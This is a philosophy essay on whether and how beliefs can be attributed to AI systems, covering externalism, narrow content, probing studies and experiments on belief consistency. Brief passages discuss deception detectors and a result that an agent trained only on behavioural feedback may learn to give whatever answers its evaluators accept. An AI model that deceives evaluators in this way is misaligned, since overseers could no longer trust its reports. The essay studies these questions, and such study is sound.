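Researchers already have partial methods for identifying what an AI system represents. In one study that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from the network's internal activity whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the pattern represents the tile, because the pattern carries information about the tile and the network uses that information to choose its moves.

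The probe's output depends on the environment as well as the network, even though the method seems to examine only the network. To train the probe, the researchers had to know where the tiles really were. If the same network had learned from another game with exactly the same structure, they would have labelled the same activity with that game's pieces.

Researchers located the part of a model most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Like Stich's Mrs T., who could say that McKinley was assassinated but not that he was dead, the model has part of the pattern that goes with the belief. Whether that is enough to say that it believes the tower is in Rome may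 depend on why someone is asking.

Methods that avoid a separate search for each fact have other limits. Researchers have extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but these mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer.

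### Chalmers's replies to externalism

Chalmers raises externalism as an objection to his own programme. If a system represents water only because it has the right causal connection to water, then we could know everything about its computation and still not know what it believes. He gives three replies.

Chalmers first suggests that the interpreter can use facts about the environment as well as the computation. This is easy for Ann's and Ben's agents, because the log can record which computer each copy was using and somebody can look in the folder. He acknowledges that it may be unclear in advance how to specify the environment, and that some of the facts may be unknown. Theories also differ on whether what a model's words refer to depends on its training text, its designers or the people it talks to, so an interpreter would have to choose a theory before knowing which facts to record.

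The second reply is to log only narrow content, which duplicates share. Chalmers holds that all mental states have both narrow and wide content, and he thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes. The log entry for both copies might be that the file is missing from the computer this copy is using. Anyone who read that entry could predict that both copies would restore the backup.

Narrow content would also be enough to judge whether the copies are honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) count an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it reports what is most probable according to the agent's own model of its environment. On these definitions, Ben's copy is honest but not truthful. They leave the problem of content aside by assuming that the agent and its questioner mean the same thing by their questions. They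 also prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The agent may instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. This is why someone might want a log drawn from the system's workings as well as its answers.

Not all the objections to narrow content carry over to AI systems. Stich complained that narrow content sorted people too coarsely for accurate laws, while the opposite worry was that hardly any two people would share the same narrow content. Neither objection matters much when researchers are logging a single system, but both matter when they want to say that two different models share a belief.

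Chalmers's account of narrow content is harder to apply to a language model. On this account, the content of a thought depends on which complete descriptions of the world should lead the thinker to accept it. If a model accepts a sentence when a description is worded one way and rejects it when the same description is worded another way, someone has to decide which response reflects the content and which is a mistake. People are inconsistent too, but the account was always an idealisation when applied to them.

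A possible AI counterpart to Mirror Man is a single system that contains two copies of a network, one monitoring Ann's computer and the other monitoring Ben's. If the whole system is one thinker, it also has two matching thoughts at the same time, one true and one false. It seems natural to reply that there are two thinkers, as Hattiangadi suggested about the two halves of Mirror Man's brain. That reply is less natural if the copies pool their findings and write one report.

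Chalmers's third reply is a compromise in which the interpreter can use facts about the environment where they are available, and elsewhere use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Earlier critics of narrow content objected that words like "liquid" may themselves have wide content. This matters less for a log, because its readers usually live in the same world as the system and only need to understand the description. But "around here" is not very clear for a chatbot, which might be running in one country while answering a question about somebody's kitchen in another.

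The compromise seems the best of the three for practical purposes. A narrow description is usually enough to predict which command an agent will send. But someone has to look at Ben's folder to find out whether the command was a mistake, just as someone has to check Jones's lottery ticket to find out whether he has won.

### Whether attributed beliefs predict choices

A thought log would be of little use if AI systems were too erratic for beliefs to predict what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on three kinds of problem. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each kind of problem had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about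 every case.

Three of the questions asked how likely something was. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient, and twelve of these specified a probability threshold, how bad different errors would be, or the terms of a bet. The researchers matched these versions so that a consistent agent would treat them alike. For example, suppose *z* is the probability of disease and missing a case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. Then testing is worthwhile if *rz* > 1 − *z*, or equivalently if *z* > 1/(*r* + 1). If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent.

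Smolin and Wilder represented a model's belief about each case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1. They inferred this number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(*z*), with β_j > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The condition on β_j means that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour and calling it a belief would mean very little.

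The inferred belief predicted the answers of the most capable models well. When the researchers used it to rank cases by the answer a model would give, the rankings scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The belief accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. It still predicted well for a type of problem or a way of framing decisions that the researchers had not used to fit their formula. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

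Weaker models were less consistent. Many required a higher probability before choosing an action if the question described it as a bet. Such effects largely disappeared in the strongest model the researchers tested for them.

This is fairly strong evidence that the notion of belief is useful for predicting how capable models behave, at least in problems of this kind. But the questions specified what the model should try to achieve, so the study does not show that researchers could infer a model's beliefs and goals at the same time. The results also have no bearing on whether content depends on the environment, so individualists and externalists could both accept them. The models received a written description of each patient and would presumably have answered the same way if the patient had not existed.

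### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Predicting several of a system's answers at one moment differs from predicting how it will change its mind. For an observer who began with no opinion about a coin, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest an even chance of heads on the next toss. But another head should move the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's *content*, and the number of new observations that prediction is worth the belief's *weight*.

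Li and colleagues gave coin-toss evidence to nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sometimes a model read a record of 64 tosses one by one, and sometimes only the numbers of heads and tails. Both give the same evidence, so an ideal observer should treat them the same way. For six of the models, the researchers picked out cases in which the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, and then added the same sixteen new tosses. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary, and the sixth model treated the two alike.

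Across all nine models, a record of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53 new observations, and a summary between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. For the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses was worth 9 observations when it was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it was asked how likely the next toss was to land heads.

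When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses to them. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the evidence came as a summary or a record. Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no separate count of the evidence behind an answer and have to recover it from the text each time. Among the newer commercial systems they tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

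Li and colleagues conclude that "the model believes p" is an incomplete description, since it leaves out which question revealed the belief and how firmly the model holds it. This agrees with Stich's view that people who say the same thing may be in states with rather different causal patterns. But the differences all come from what the model has read, so they are inside the system once it is running. They therefore bear on context-sensitivity and not on Twin Earth. They also damage belief attribution less than they may seem to, because a more detailed attribution can include how firmly the model holds the belief.

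The two studies are compatible. Smolin and Wilder held the evidence fixed and tested whether one degree of belief could predict many answers, whereas Li and colleagues changed the evidence afterwards. The second test is harder, and a log that listed only probabilities would fail it.

### When a prompt changes what a system believes

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has changed its belief or is only saying something different. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss this because a deception detector needs clear examples of a model saying what it does not believe. They gave Google's model Gemini an instruction stating that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

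Smith and colleagues compared this with prompts in which a model plays a role, such as a secret agent whom the President questions about a security breach. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always said again that it was Gemini. They think the secret agent's lies were probably fiction, whereas the statement about Qwen had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

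Gemini's situation resembles that of Heimson, the madman who believes he is Hume. A Qwen model given the same instruction would also say it was Qwen, and would be right. The comparison is only partial, because Gemini and Qwen have different weights and so are not duplicates. Perhaps Gemini was just obeying an instruction, though that would not easily explain why the word "pretend" made a difference.

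Whether the prompt counts as part of the surroundings depends on what the believer is. If the believer is the set of weights, the prompt is part of its surroundings, and the same believer thinks it is Gemini in some conversations and Qwen in others. If the believer is the model running on a particular prompt, the prompt is part of its internal state. On this second view, two running systems with different prompts are not duplicates, so a difference in their beliefs does not support externalism.

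Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on whether to attribute beliefs to a model's weights or to a particular run. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. Answers that followed one passage still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. For prediction, it therefore makes sense to attribute some beliefs to the weights and others to a particular run.

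### Contact with the world or success in prediction

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks that belief requires more than consistent answers. He distinguishes a bare language model from the larger system that contains it. The bare model only works out which words are likely to come next, and he argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. (Nobody would say that a model knows that twinkle twinkle little because it expects "little" to follow "Twinkle, twinkle".)

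Shanahan thought it at least made sense to ask whether the larger system has beliefs. To have beliefs about the world people share, a system must be able to revise them in light of evidence from that world. He thought a simple question-answering program could not do this, but that talk of belief became more reasonable for systems that consulted outside sources, checked claims against images or controlled robots. He remained cautious even about these, because they had not learned language by living among other speakers.

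Shanahan was describing the chatbots of 2022. An agent like Ben's can look in the folder, discover the spreadsheet and correct its notes, so it meets more of his conditions than they did. His view also differs from externalism about content. An externalist can say that Ben's agent has a belief about Ben's file because of where it is running, while Shanahan asks instead whether the agent has the abilities that any believer needs. Fodor, by contrast, was willing to say that a program with no real blocks to move had beliefs about blocks, all of them false.

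Following Dennett, Smith and colleagues take the more permissive view that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. On this view, the results for capable models are direct evidence that the models have beliefs, even if they have never had contact with a patient or a werewolf.

This view leaves open whether content is wide or narrow. If "behaviour" means the command an agent sends, one description predicts the behaviour of both Ann's agent and Ben's. If it means recovering a deleted file or overwriting a good one, a prediction also requires knowledge of the computers. Stich and his critics similarly disagreed about whether the behaviour psychology had to explain was signing the papers or selling the car.

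A sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that the systems have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder say explicitly that their results allow this. The sceptic can point to Ned Block's example, mentioned by Smith and colleagues, of a machine that looks up every response in an enormous table. Such a machine might be as predictable as a rational person, but nothing in it would resemble reasoning. This is a good reason to doubt that predictive success is *sufficient* for belief, but a weaker reason to doubt that language models have beliefs, because they do not look up complete answers and the Othello study found internal states with some of the right causes and effects.

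Chalmers suggests that researchers can carry on without settling the matter by attributing "generalised" attitudes, which need not involve a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature in this sense. A sceptic could then use a thought log while denying that it records thoughts. But generalised attitudes raise the same problem about surroundings, since what a thermostat represents also depends on which room it is in.

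### Which difficulties are special to machines

The argument from duplicates applies to both people and machines. Ben's agent is wrong because of what is in Ben's folder, and Jones would be wrong about the lottery if the announcer had misread the number. The main difference is practical. People usually know where another person is and take the surroundings into account without noticing, but an engineer may have thousands of identical copies running and a log that does not record which computer each was using.

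Stich's point that attributions vary with the speaker's purposes applies to people as well as machines. Someone who wants to know what Gemini will say next can report that it believes it is Qwen, while someone investigating its origins may hesitate, as people did over Robin and his chicory. Li and colleagues also cite research in which people's confidence depended more on how striking the evidence was than on how much there was, so badly weighted beliefs are common among humans too.

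Unstable beliefs are a problem for both people and machines, but a greater one for machines. Chalmers points out that people can also be in between believing something and not believing it. Smith and colleagues think that the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of humans or animals. They add that nobody is sure what language models want, if they want anything, and that a system that only converses has few actions to compare with its words. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer what it believes from where it goes.

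Two difficulties seem to be new. First, a set of weights can take part in many conversations at once, with different apparent beliefs in each, so it is unclear which thing is the believer. For human beings, this question arises only in stories such as Mirror Man's. Second, some systems have had no contact with the world except through text. This is a reason for caution in attributing beliefs to a bare language model, but a much weaker one for an agent that can open a folder and see whether a file is there.
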